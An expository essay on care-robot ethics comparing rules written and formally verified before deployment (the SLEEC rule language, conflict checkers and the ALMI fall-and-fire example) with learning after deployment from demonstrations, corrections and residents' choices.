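# Encoding a robot's conduct before deployment or letting it learn afterwards, with care robots as the main case

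## What has to be settled before a robot starts work

A care robot helps with the daily life, health or company of an older, ill or disabled person, at home or in an institution. RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary*, the closing report of a European research project on robots and the law, gives the examples of bringing food or medication, helping someone bathe and serving as a memory aid. The robot has to behave lawfully and decently towards people, even though it will meet some situations its makers never imagined. Engineers, lawyers and ethicists disagree about how to achieve this. Some would foresee the robot's dealings with people, turn the law and other norms (legal, ethical, social or cultural standards of conduct) into rules, and check the robot against those rules before anyone uses it. Others would let the robot, once it is in use, learn or work out for itself what to do.

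A care robot enters a living room and finds the resident lying on the floor, awake. It asks whether it should call for help, and she tells it not to. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) works through almost this scene for ALMI, a prototype home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Together with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona, the ALMI team chose to build for two situations, cooking a simple pasta dish and responding to an emergency such as a fall.

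Somebody has to settle which norms apply to the woman on the floor. A duty of care favours calling for help, but respect for her right to run her own life favours holding off. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports what residents, relatives and caregivers want from these robots. One caregiver called residents' safety "the top priority", and participants wanted the robot to raise an alert when a resident has a sudden health problem. A resident who has just refused a call may not put safety first. Under the formal rules of Calinescu and colleagues, her refusal stops the robot from calling, but only for a short time. Somebody also has to decide how long that time is and what should happen when it ends.

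The robot also has to register that a person is lying on the floor, that she has answered, and that the answer was a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues show how easily this goes wrong. Their first version of the rule blocked the call for help whenever the person did not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never have called for help when someone was unconscious. Fixing the rule requires a new capability, meaning something the robot can detect or do that can therefore be used in a rule. The robot must be able to tell whether the person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

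A robot may also get no usable signal that someone has fallen, and then even a perfect rule for responding to falls cannot help. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a scenario in which a resident called Rose falls without her alert bracelet on, apparently too weak to call out to a robot more than two metres away. Her robot had lost its connection to the home hub and had been asking aloud for help without success, most likely because Rose did not understand the problem.

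Designers have to decide separately what the robot does next. It could ring the emergency services, contact a relative, or stay beside her and ask again in a minute. Designers also have to decide which part of the software handles this. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes nine rules for an assistive robot, some of which govern how it encourages a user who stops short during physical exercises. In the paper, the robot's ordinary mission software handles severe physical problems, not the nine rules, and somebody still has to write that software.

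Deployment is when a robot starts work with real users. Design time is the period before deployment, and run time is the period while the robot works. The dispute is over how much of the robot's conduct should be settled in each period. Even Calinescu and colleagues, who want a robot to pass formal checks before deployment, concede that an individual's social or cultural preferences may stay unknown until then.

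### Fixed responses, reasoning and learning

People use the word "adaptive" for machines that have little in common, and this confuses much of the argument about care robots.

Some robots have fixed responses. Their makers decide at design time what the robot does in each kind of situation, and it does the same in every home. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example for a healthcare robot. When the user tells it to open the curtains, it opens them unless the user is undressed. Then it leaves them shut and explains why, but if the undressed user is highly distressed, it opens them. A fixed response can therefore depend on the circumstances, and designers can add as many exceptions as they can think of.

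Developers can also fix a robot's responses without writing the rules by hand. They can train a policy, the learned mapping from what a robot senses to what it does, on a large stock of examples and then freeze it, so that all the learning happens at design time. The robot may still act in ways its developers did not expect when it enters an unfamiliar room, but the policy itself will not change over time.

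A robot can also work out its response at run time without changing how it reasons. Its makers supply norms and a procedure for applying them, and both stay the same from one case to the next. Suppose the resident on the floor refuses help in slurred speech, and nobody wrote a rule that mentions slurring. Such a robot might link the slurring to a possible stroke, infer that she may be in no state to weigh the risk, and call a nurse.

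Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues (2017), in *Regulatory challenges of robotics*, expected that certain robots would have to "reason" explicitly with legal norms, or at least carry out particular norms in particular circumstances. In their example, a self-driving car hard-coded to drive on the right cannot enter the United Kingdom, so it has to be able to adopt the English traffic rules. A car could do this without learning anything, by carrying both sets of rules and switching between them at the border.

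Learning after deployment is any change in a robot's behaviour that comes from experience in use. A rough test is to put the robot in the same situation twice, with the same information from its sensors. If it acts differently the second time because of what happened in between, it has learned. For example, participants in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* wanted a robot to match its walking speed to the resident it accompanies. A robot that measures her pace and keeps level with her is only reacting, but one that sets off slowly on Tuesday because she was slow on Monday has learned a little. Learning that she usually refuses help after a fall and is usually fine may be a short technical step from there, but it is a much larger moral one.

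It also matters where the learning takes place. A robot that learns on site changes its own behaviour in the resident's home. It can adapt to one person's speech and habits, so two robots that left the factory identical may end up acting differently. Perhaps nobody will notice the change, even within the household.

With learning across a fleet, the maker gathers records from many robots, retrains the policy on its own premises and sends out an update. Each robot's policy stays fixed between updates, so the maker can test the new version before releasing it. But one mistake in an update reaches every home, including those where nothing like the original events took place, and records of private life have to leave the house. Leenes and colleagues treated care robots as networked devices whose data may be processed anywhere from the device to the cloud. They also expected robots to become software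 platforms that run other companies' applications, as smartphones do, in which case "the maker" may be several firms.

Some updates involve no learning. If a parliament changes the law on consent and the maker sends out a new rule to match, the robot changes because of that rule, not because of its experience in use.

### Why the law makes the choice pressing

Law mostly works on people who can understand a rule and have something to lose by breaking it. A care worker who overrides a resident's refusal knows they risk a complaint, dismissal or a lawsuit. A robot has no job or savings to lose. Developers do use numerical penalties in reinforcement learning, where they train a policy by trial and error, but those penalties are a tool for shaping the robot's behavior. A court can't impose them after the fact to deter the next robot.

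Leenes and colleagues define regulation as the intentional attempt to influence the behaviour of people, or of other entities with a legal capacity to act. Robots have no such capacity, so regulation targets the people who design, build or work with them. In the textbook *Regulating the new*, Leenes (2026) similarly holds that in most cases the law regulates the use of a technology, not the technology itself. On liability, RoboLaw likewise found that none of the existing legal regimes it examined could hold a robot liable, though they might hold its manufacturer, owner or user liable.

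Andrea Bertolini, a legal scholar who described the project's approach in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014), thought this arrangement also held for robots that can learn. Bertolini argued that the ability to learn and adapt does not by itself change a robot's standing as a product, an object for people to use. Bertolini also rejected the common complaint that no law applies to robots. A judge has to decide whatever case comes to court, so existing law covers a new machine from the moment it exists.

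The woman on the floor therefore has legal protection from the first day, however the engineers built the robot. But that protection does not make the robot comply. People have to choose how to do that before the robot enters her home, because letting it learn later is also a decision made at design time.

### Techno-regulation and the origin of the debate

One such method is techno-regulation, which legal scholars had named before care robots became a concern. It means enforcing a norm by building it into a technology, so that breaking the norm is hard or impossible. *Abort, Retry, Fail* (van den Berg and Leenes, 2013) uses the standard example of a speed bump, which leaves drivers much less choice about obeying the speed limit than a road sign does.

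RoboLaw brought this line of thought to robots. It was the first project devoted entirely to law and robotics to be funded by the European Commission's research framework programmes, and its members came from universities in Italy, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany. It was holding workshops by late 2012, and a meeting in Munich in October 2013 brought together insurers, car companies, trade unions, practitioners of robotic surgery and associations of cyborgs (people who regard themselves as part machine). The guidelines it delivered to the Commission in September 2014 deal separately with automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots, and contain no general code for robots. According to Bertolini, this is because "robot" is a word from science fiction with no technical meaning in engineering or law.

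Two of the collaborators, Ronald Leenes and Federica Lucivero, addressed the robot's own conduct most directly in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots* (2014 volume, published online in January 2015). They observed that working roboticists had ignored Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because they were busy with matters such as locomotion and obstacle avoidance, and that there was a wide gap between morality and function. Yet a hospital robot should not interrupt a mourning family. Leenes and Lucivero distinguished regulation imposed on robots, by robots and in robots, and separated rules that aim at human behaviour from rules that aim at the robot's. In a care home, a safety standard for manufacturers would aim at human behaviour, as would a robot that switches off a cooker its user has forgotten. A rule built into a robot to keep it out of the mourners' room would aim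 at the robot's behaviour. They argued that designers and regulators must find ways to make robots' behaviour comply with legal norms, and that regulation by design is one way to do this.

The example of the mourning family also shows why this is much harder than building a speed bump. A bump works the same way on every car, whoever is driving, but the hospital robot has to recognise grief, or at least some reliable sign of it.

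By 2017 Leenes, Lucivero and their RoboLaw colleagues were calling embedded norms "a necessity if we want to have robots in our midst". They noted in the same passage that norms differ between countries and change over time, so robots will have to cope with these differences and changes themselves. RoboLaw had already reported another difficulty: legal language often has an open texture, meaning that its words leave some cases undecided until they arise. Leenes and colleagues also worried about legitimacy, since designers may fix the norms without consulting the people who live with them, and users may discover what their robot permits only by trial and error.

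Some people were arguing for learning at the same time. *EPINET workshop report*, by Rommetveit, Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues, describes a workshop in Utrecht in February 2014 at which one ethicist treated a robot's autonomy as its capacity to learn and thought social robots could not work socially without it. A roboticist who worked with autistic children and people with dementia was warier, and asked whether an adaptive robot might convert to a different religion from the one it had been taught. Another participant asked who should encode the norms in the first place. In *Even Angels Need the Rules*, Pagallo thought virtue ethics, which starts from good character, suited unpredictable robots because it allows for learning by trial and error what makes a robot's behaviour good or bad. Pagallo still thought rules were necessary.

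Some people would write a robot's rules before deployment and check the robot against them, while others would let it keep learning among the people it serves. A third group would fix the rules but let the robot interpret them on the spot, and a fourth would allow learning within limits that people set in advance. The four groups disagree about how much designers can foresee, whether anyone can show that a changing robot is safe and lawful, who answers for harm that nobody foresaw, and who decides when the person in care disagrees with a rule.

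## The case for writing the rules before deployment

The first argument for settling a care robot's conduct before deployment is that its mistakes could harm the people in its care. If ALMI, the prototype home robot in the opening example, had to learn from experience when to respect a refusal of help and when to override it, it would learn partly from its errors. Those errors might leave someone who needed an ambulance on the floor for an hour, or bring an ambulance crew to someone who had clearly said no. A person with dementia may be unable to consent to the robot learning from its experience with them, and may not notice that it is doing so.

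In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) expect people to want assurance about a robot's moral principles before they leave an elderly relative or a child in its care. They also thought machines of the time were too poor at ethical dilemmas and legal reasoning to derive the rules themselves. That second argument is weaker now, because machine reasoning has improved enormously since 2022. The argument about assurance has weakened less, because it concerns what a family can know beforehand, however clever the robot is.

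Written rules also give people something definite to argue about. If a rule makes the robot wait four minutes before calling for help, a daughter can object that four minutes is too long, and a nurse can explain why it might not be. Nobody can object in that way to the millions of numbers in a trained policy. Townsend and colleagues do not expect everyone to agree. They think people may have to live with some moral conflicts, and that handing these to a machine would only shift the argument to whether the machine should be deciding at all. In their view, the rules are legitimate because users, carers, lawyers and others take part in writing them.

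Writing the rules first also leaves time to abandon the robot. Calinescu and colleagues would deploy a robot only if it passes every stage of their process, and they count cancelling one that fails as a good outcome. For example, stakeholders may not agree on what the robot should do, or the robot may no longer be useful once engineers have removed the capabilities that caused trouble. A developer who finds this out after deployment has to take the robot away from people who have come to rely on it. However, the process is only a proposal, and a firm that has spent most of its budget by the last stage will be tempted to decide that its robot has passed.

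### From values to rules

Designers were trying to build values into care robots before anyone worked out this process. Value-sensitive design means building moral values into a technology through its design. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe adapted it to care robots as care-centred value-sensitive design, which starts from the values involved in a particular care practice, such as lifting or bathing a patient.

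The philosopher Tom Sorell, working with Heather Draper on the European project ACCOMPANY, proposed six values for care robots. A 2014 University of Warwick article, *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics supplemented for 21st century care robots*, lists them as autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these values conflict, Sorell would generally put autonomy first and let the older person's wishes prevail over those of worried carers. He allows exceptions for people who lack legal capacity or are highly dependent, and for people whose way of living is very likely to leave them needing rescue.

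Sorell's general principle applies to the woman on the floor who refuses to let the robot call for help, and the exception about rescue quite possibly does too. A designer could accept all six values and still not know whether the robot should call, or after how many minutes. Townsend and colleagues developed their method to turn values like these into instructions a machine can follow. The instructions are called SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them, and they take the form "when this happens, do that, unless...".

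Calinescu and colleagues make this method part of a five-stage process. A team lists the robot's capabilities, draws up rules with stakeholders, checks the rules for flaws, builds the robot, and verifies that it obeys the rules. If the team finds a problem at any stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

The list of capabilities comes first because the rules can refer only to what is on it. Capabilities also affect which norms are relevant. Townsend and colleagues point out that a robot that detects movement with a camera raises many privacy questions, while one that uses an infrared sensor raises few. And if a robot can tell that someone is unwell, the duty of care suggests that it should also be able to alert a carer.

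Calinescu and colleagues sort capabilities into events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which the robot can look up whenever it needs them. ALMI's events include `HumanOnFloor`, `SmokeDetectorAlarm` and `CallEmergencySupport`. Its measures include `humanAssents`, which records whether the person agrees to a call. The robot could detect a fall and make a call without this measure, but the team added it after consulting general frameworks on AI ethics.

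In the next stage, stakeholders turn principles into rules. No sensor can detect autonomy, so they choose an observable proxy for it, such as assent, which a robot with voice recognition can ask for. A proxy always leaves out part of the principle, and Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of rules about privacy will not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

The stakeholders then write a simple rule and look for ways it could do harm. The first version of the curtains rule described earlier was based on respect for autonomy and required the robot to open the curtains when the user told it to. Somebody pointed out that the user might be undressed, so the group added a defeater, the "unless" part of a rule, which cancels or replaces the usual response. But refusing an order may badly upset the user, which the group judged a severe harm, so they added a second defeater under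 which the robot opens the curtains if an undressed user is highly distressed.

Townsend and colleagues settle such conflicts by asking which principle matters most in the setting and whether the severity of harm on each side is high, moderate or low. The stakeholders judge, rather than calculate, that distress outweighs privacy, and a different group might judge otherwise. They stop when further exceptions no longer seem to add anything relevant, though they can't be sure they have found them all. Townsend and colleagues mention one that their final version leaves out: at night, with the lights off, the robot could open the curtains without exposing an undressed user to anyone.

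### How a rule is written

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define a small language for SLEEC rules, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A rule looks like this, with the parts in square brackets optional:

```
when EVENT [and CONDITION] then RESPONSE [within TIME]
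unless CONDITION [then OTHER RESPONSE]
```

The conditions are tests on measures. A writer can add an "otherwise" clause as a fallback in case the robot misses a deadline. A response may forbid an event, but only for a stated time, because an unlimited ban would permanently disable that capability.

The language requires precision, so experts who tried it had to pick a number instead of writing "in a few minutes". They can, however, name a quantity in a rule and leave its value open until deployment, when it can reflect the user's preferences. A resident and her family could therefore decide how long her robot should respect a refusal, within a rule that others wrote beforehand.

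A rule may have several defeaters, and the last one listed whose condition holds determines the response. If that defeater specifies no response, the rule requires nothing.

It is easy to make mistakes when writing these rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues report a rule for a robot that helps people dress: when the user has fallen, the robot calls support within one minute, unless the user does not assent, unless there is an emergency. They explain the rule as requiring assent except in an emergency. But no response follows "unless there is an emergency", so under the language's definitions the rule does not require a call in an emergency, even if the user has agreed to one. To require the call they seem to have intended, they would have to repeat the instruction to call support after the word "emergency".

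Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, approach the same problem through the meaning of "unless". Suppose Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome. It's tempting to conclude that if she is in Rome she does not attend. But she might join remotely, and the sentence would still be true. So "A unless B" means only that if B is false, A holds. SLEEC rules usually go on to say what happens when B is true, with the words "in which case". "A unless B, in which case C" therefore means:

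(if not B, then A) and (if B, then C)

Applying this twice to the curtains rule gives three ordinary conditional statements: one for a dressed user, one for an undressed user who is not highly distressed, and one for an undressed user who is highly distressed. Standard logic software can then work out what the robot ought to do from what it has sensed.

However, Troquard and colleagues rank exceptions slightly differently from Getir Yaman and colleagues. In the Troquard version of the curtains rule, distress matters only if the user is undressed. If someone read the dressing robot's fall rule the same way, the emergency clause would matter only when assent was missing, and a fallen user who agreed to a call would get one. Both teams start from the method of Townsend and colleagues, but the same words could produce different behaviour. Anyone who approves a set of rules needs to know which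 reading the robot's software uses.

### Two flaws in ALMI's rules

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the rest of the process with three rules for ALMI. R1 is about meals. When a mealtime arrives, the robot tells the user within ten minutes, unless the user is busy, in which case it reminds them later. The other two are about emergencies. R2 deals with fire:

```
when SmokeDetectorAlarm
then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
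```

R3 deals with falls. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it has to call emergency support within four minutes, but the rule has a defeater:

```
unless (not humanAssents)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

If the person does not agree to a call, the robot waits four minutes. Each rule looks reasonable by itself. Suppose a woman falls and does not agree to a call, and the smoke alarm goes off one minute later.

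| Minutes after the fall | What happens | Under R3 | Under R2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | She is on the floor and does not assent | No call until minute 4 | Nothing required yet |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | No call | Call due by minute 3 |
| 3 | The deadline for the fire call arrives | No call | Last chance to call |
| 4 | The ban on calling ends | Call allowed | Already broken |

By minute 3 the robot has to break one of the rules. The same thing happens whenever the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. If it sounds *a* minutes after the fall, R2 requires a call at some point between *a* and *a* + 2. R3 rules out the whole period from 0 to 4. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define "not within" so that the ban includes both ends of the period. No permitted moment is left if *a* + 2 is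 4 or less, which means that *a* is 2 or less. (Calinescu and colleagues put the ban at three minutes in their discussion but at four in their table of rules, and the timeline here follows the table.)

If the alarm sounds at minute 3, the robot can obey both rules by calling between minutes 4 and 5. But it would then have left a fallen woman in a possibly burning flat for over a minute because she had not agreed to a call about her fall. A check for conflicts won't detect this, since neither rule is broken, so people have to notice it themselves.

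Getir Yaman and colleagues built a checker that finds conflicts between pairs of rules. It uses tock-CSP, a process algebra, which is a mathematical notation for systems that run side by side. In tock-CSP, an event named "tock" marks each unit of time. The software turns each rule into a process that waits for its trigger and then restricts what may happen next. After the smoke alarm, the process for R2 lets two minutes pass and then allows no more time to pass until there is a call. After a fall without assent, the process for R3 lets time pass but blocks any call.

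The checker runs the two processes together, allows a shared event only when both permit it, and searches for a sequence of events that leaves them stuck. With R2 and R3, it reaches a point where nothing can happen, because R2 blocks the passing of time and R3 blocks the call, and it reports the events that led there. It also reports cases where time can still pass but no other event can ever occur. A related check finds rules that another rule makes redundant.

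Rules with no events in common can't conflict, so the checker skips those pairs. For example, it doesn't need to compare ALMI's rule about meals with its rules about emergencies. A set of 21 rules for the dressing robot has 210 pairs, and the checker had to examine only 49. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical robot to need tens of rules, not hundreds. If they are right, the checking should stay manageable, and a resident's family could read the whole set in an evening.

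Calinescu and colleagues deal with the conflict between R2 and R3 by shortening R3's ban on calling to one minute.

Even without R2, R3 would also have the flaw described at the start. It treats an unconscious woman like one who says no, because `humanAssents` is false in both cases. R3 therefore forbids a call for four minutes and requires nothing afterwards.

Comparing rules in pairs would not reveal this, because R3 conflicts with the robot's purpose rather than with another rule here. Feng and colleagues therefore built a checker that examines all the rules at once, together with statements of what the robot must be able to do and what must never happen. It translates them into logic and checks whether any sequence of events could satisfy them all. The rules are over-restrictive if no sequence that obeys them contains the behaviour people want. They are insufficient if some sequence that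 obeys them all contains behaviour people want to prevent.

Feng and colleagues give an example in which one rule has the robot call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall, and another has it leave the user within 15 minutes of that call. The robot will therefore have left within 25 minutes of the fall. The two rules do not conflict with each other, but together they prevent the robot from staying with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes, which the stakeholders may also want.

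Someone still has to specify what the robot is for. The checker can reveal the problem with unconscious people only after someone has stated that the robot must be able to get help for a person who does not respond. Anyone who has thought of that requirement can probably see what is wrong with R3 without the checker. The checker is more useful when a wanted behaviour depends on several rules and their deadlines, as with the robot that leaves too soon. Checks of this kind have found dozens of flaws in the rules for other systems.

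To help fix the rules, the people who wrote them also need to understand a checker's reports. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, found that an earlier version of the whole-set tool gave users too much to read. To explain a conflict in ALMI's rules, it listed 15 measures, while the new version lists only the three that people needed. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions, and all four worked faster with the new one. This is thin evidence, because only four people took part and the new version also autocompleted their typing. But it suggests that people who aren't software developers can find and fix faults in a robot's rules.

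### The repaired rule

The repair adds the test for responsiveness mentioned earlier, as a new measure called `userResponsive`. Calinescu and colleagues call the repaired rule R3'. It still has the robot call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, but its defeater, with the shorter ban, now reads:

```
unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
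```

If the woman is unconscious, `userResponsive` is false, the defeater does not apply, and the robot has to call within four minutes. If she answers and refuses, it must not call for one minute. After that minute, R3' allows the robot to call but doesn't require it to, so ALMI's designers still have to decide whether it should.

The new measure can also be wrong, and some of its errors do more harm than others. If a resident has taken out her hearing aids and does not hear the question, the robot will treat her as unresponsive and call for help she may not want. If the robot mistakes a voice on the television for her reply, it may treat an unconscious woman as awake but not assenting. It will then hold off, which is the failure the repair was supposed to prevent.

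The shorter ban also leaves one conflict with R2. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds and 90 seconds later, before the robot has called, the woman falls and refuses help. R2 requires the robot to call within the next 30 seconds, but R3' forbids a call for the next 60. The clash arises whenever the alarm comes between one and two minutes before the fall and the robot has not yet called. A robot that always called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid the problem, but R2 allows it to wait. A team therefore has to repeat its checks after every repair, even a small one. Getir Yaman and colleagues show that their pairwise checker catches a very similar clash between two rules for a firefighting drone, so running it again on the repaired rules should expose this one.

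### Building the robot and verifying it

In the fourth stage, engineers connect the terms in the rules to parts of the robot, such as linking `HumanOnFloor` to a fall detector and `humanAssents` to the result of a spoken exchange. They also organise the training data around the distinctions in the rules, so that the robot learns both from falls where the person assents and from falls where they do not. Finally, they turn the rules into guardrails, which are separate from the policy and block or replace actions that break a rule. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* develops this approach further. If the procedure for consent changes, engineers can revise a guardrail without retraining the whole robot.

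This stage can introduce new differences between the rules and the robot. Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail for R3' that stops applying when the smoke alarm sounds. This sensibly resolves the remaining conflict with R2, but R3' does not state this exception, so a relative who read the rules would not learn of it. The team could add the exception to R3' as another defeater. But defeaters test measures, and the smoke alarm is an event, so the robot would also need a measure that records whether an alarm is active.

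They also describe the guardrail as blocking the call unless the person assents, and leave out the test for responsiveness, presumably for brevity. An engineer who followed this description literally would build a robot that again fails to make the call for an unconscious woman.

The final stage is formal verification, a mathematical check that a model of a system obeys its rules in every case the model allows. Engineers draw the robot's control software as a diagram of states and transitions in a notation called RoboChart. Software translates the diagram into the same process algebra that the pairwise checker uses. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events that the robot could produce but a rule forbids, and returns any it finds as a counterexample.

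Calinescu and colleagues give a counterexample for a version of ALMI whose engineers had accidentally put finishing the current task ahead of emergencies. At mealtime, when the user is free, the robot tells her about the meal and goes to fetch the ingredients. She then falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon its errand and two more to confirm her assent and call for help. The call comes five minutes after the fall, one minute later than the rule allows.

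The fall detector worked in this case, and she wanted help. The delay came from how the robot ordered its tasks. A tester who staged falls only while the robot stood idle would have seen it call promptly every time. The model checker covers every sequence the model allows, including ones nobody would think to stage.

Some of these sequences are very strange. In one that Getir Yaman and colleagues report for the dressing robot, the user falls, the robot then starts to dress them in a room at minus two degrees, and the dressing is abandoned. The robot can't meet both of the requirements that now apply, because the design gives it one minute after the fall to get through to support, but a rule makes it wait two minutes after an abandoned dressing before calling support. The wait is meant to give the user a chance to agree to another try.

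An expert on the project decided that the one-minute deadline was too strict and that the engineers should relax it. The engineers could instead have kept the faster call by exempting falls from the dressing rule. Verification found the conflict, but people still had to decide which requirement to change.

How much a successful verification proves depends on the model. Existing tools can generate a robot's control code from a RoboChart diagram, which helps ensure that the result holds for the machine as well as the diagram. Engineers have to keep the model fairly simple, because otherwise there can be too many possible situations for the software to search.

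The proof also relies on Getir Yaman and colleagues' assumption that a measure always has an answer immediately available. That is fair for a thermometer, but a robot that has to establish whether a woman on the floor assents to a call must ask her, wait and interpret her answer, and she may change her mind. Calinescu and colleagues list this difference in timescale among the problems they have yet to solve.

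The proof also does not establish that the robot detects events correctly. If ALMI's camera misses a woman lying behind the sofa, the event `HumanOnFloor` never occurs, so R3' never applies and the robot has complied with it even though she is still on the floor. The same would be true of Rose's robot in the accident scenario described earlier, which received no signal that she had fallen. Developers have to test a fall detector on many falls, in rooms like the ones where it will work, to find out how often it misses someone. A care home would need to see that error rate alongside the proof.

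## The case for learning after deployment

Engineers could write, check and verify every one of ALMI's rules without meeting the person the robot will serve. Calinescu and colleagues call an approach like theirs the only way to ensure that an AI agent acts as a human moral agent following the same norms would. But a new human care worker arrives with some training and a rough knowledge of the law, then spends weeks getting to know the resident. The worker learns that the resident is deaf in her left ear, that she means no when she says "in a minute", and that nobody sits in her late husband's chair. People who favour learning after deployment think a robot needs those weeks too, because nobody at the factory can know what will matter most in a particular home.

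No single factory setting for a feeding robot would suit everyone who needs help with eating. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) asked 21 such people what they would want from a feeding robot, and sorted their answers into 46 types of request. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until it neared their head, but another had a breathing tube in the throat and had to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the next bite during a conversation, while another felt that pressing a switch and then waiting took control away.

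Many norms of care are also hard to write down, because the people who follow them rarely put them into words. A good carer knows not to lift the spoon while someone is telling a story, and knows when to look away during dressing. A daughter who tried to list her mother's rules would probably forget most of them, but she would notice at once if a robot broke one. Her corrections while the robot works may therefore reveal norms that a design workshop would miss.

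People's needs also change. One of the 21 suggested that people might have to "keep updating the robot with the progression of the disease". Someone recovering from a stroke needs less help over time, and a robot that keeps buttoning her cardigan after she has relearned how may hold her back without breaking any rule.

The main reason for settling a robot's conduct before deployment is that a learning robot makes mistakes while it learns. Supporters of learning can reply that a robot with fixed conduct also makes mistakes, and repeats them until its maker sends an update.

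### Skills, preferences and duties

The case for learning after deployment depends largely on what the robot would learn. Getting a sleeve over a stiff arm is a skill, which arm the resident likes to put in first is a preference, and stopping when she says "stop" is, in most circumstances, a legal duty.

A robot can learn the skill by trial and error, because anyone can see whether the arm is in the sleeve. It can learn the preference from her choices, because she is the authority on what she likes. But neither method can establish the duty. If every carer on a ward wedges the fire doors open, a robot that watches them will observe a consistent habit that is still illegal.

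The better argument for learning is therefore that legal duties often depend on facts about one person, not that the robot should work out the law from what people do. The robot must respect every resident's refusal, but one resident refuses by saying no, another by turning her face to the wall, and a third says "lovely" even to things she hates. No factory setting for `humanAssents`, ALMI's record of whether someone agrees to a call for help, will be right for all three, so the robot can't comply with the duty until it has learned how its resident refuses.

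### Demonstrations and corrections

The most direct way to teach a robot is to guide its arm through the task while the robot records its path and the positions of nearby objects. After several demonstrations, software can calculate an average path and how much the demonstrations varied at each point. The robot stays close to the average where the demonstrations agree, as when a spoon enters a bowl, and has more freedom where they vary. If the bowl has moved, the robot can shift the path to fit.

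In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) chose a method of this kind because it needs few demonstrations and trains quickly. They argue that teaching a robot at home avoids gathering huge amounts of data from other people's homes, which is expensive and may expose private information. They plan to have people who care for older adults, including nurses, relatives and neighbours, teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a house at the Georgia Institute of Technology. None of the teachers will have worked with robots before, and on the last visit they will invent their own tasks. The robot will replay what it has learned, either physically or in augmented reality, so that the teacher can spot mistakes. They have published only the study's design, so it is not yet known how well carers can teach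 without an engineer in the room.

A robot trained only on good demonstrations may drift slightly off course, reach a position nobody showed it, and then make a bigger mistake. Corrections help with this. A person watches the robot work, takes over when it goes wrong, and steers it back. Engineers add these takeovers to the training data, which then includes examples of how to recover, and retrain the policy.

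In _π*0.6_, from the American company Physical Intelligence, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use corrections but warn against relying on them. Taking over from the robot is disruptive, even experts do it inconsistently, and it does little to improve finer points such as speed. Teachers can also pass on their bad habits.

### Inferring preferences from choices

Often nobody needs to demonstrate anything. If a robot offers two options and the resident picks one, it can infer something about what she wants. The standard formula comes from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. In its usual modern form, the probability that someone picks A over B is:

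```
P(A over B) = e^(β·U(A)) / (e^(β·U(A)) + e^(β·U(B)))
```

U(A) is how much she values option A, and β is how closely her choices follow her values. If β is zero, she picks at random, so the robot learns nothing from her choices. If β is large, she almost always picks the option she values more.

Suppose a robot wakes a resident at eight and doesn't know whether she would rather it opened the curtains or spoke her name. It considers two possibilities: either she values the curtains one unit more than the voice, or the voice one unit more than the curtains. It starts by treating these as equally likely and sets β to 1. Under the formula, someone who prefers the curtains picks them about 73% of the time, and someone who prefers the voice picks the curtains about 27% of the time. Each choice therefore shifts the robot's estimate:

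| Morning | Her choice | Probability that she prefers the curtains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any choice | – | 50% |
| 1 | Curtains | 73% |
| 2 | Curtains | 88% |
| 3 | Curtains | 95% |
| 4 | Voice | 88% |

By the second morning the robot has seen two choices, so it gets the 88% by squaring 0.73 and 0.27 and dividing the first square by the sum of the two. Most practical systems also describe each option by features such as brightness and noise, and estimate how much the resident cares about each one. The robot can then use her choices about curtains to help predict whether she would like a bedside lamp she has never tried.

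Correct arithmetic can still lead the robot to the wrong conclusion. On the fourth morning she may have asked for the voice only because she had a hospital appointment and wanted to be sure of waking up. Adding up preferences for separate features can mislead too. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, give the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one. A robot that added these preferences together would be fast and silent, which this person might strongly dislike because it would startle them.

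Comparisons are also tiring. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so 18 options make 153 pairs. Shankar and colleagues asked 10 adults with paralysis to judge videos of a kitchen robot, to find out how fast it should move, how close it should come and how often it should announce what it was doing. The researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, by which time people had made about 41 choices. At that pace, the full set of 153 would have taken nearly two hours.

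The same people took a little over six minutes to say or type their thoughts in their own words. A language model sorted their remarks using a framework that occupational therapists use, and turned them into simple instructions, such as keeping further away when approaching the user's side. Three therapists judged the results safe and faithful to what people had said, but noted that the system would not adapt by itself, for instance by making fewer announcements as someone grew used to the robot.

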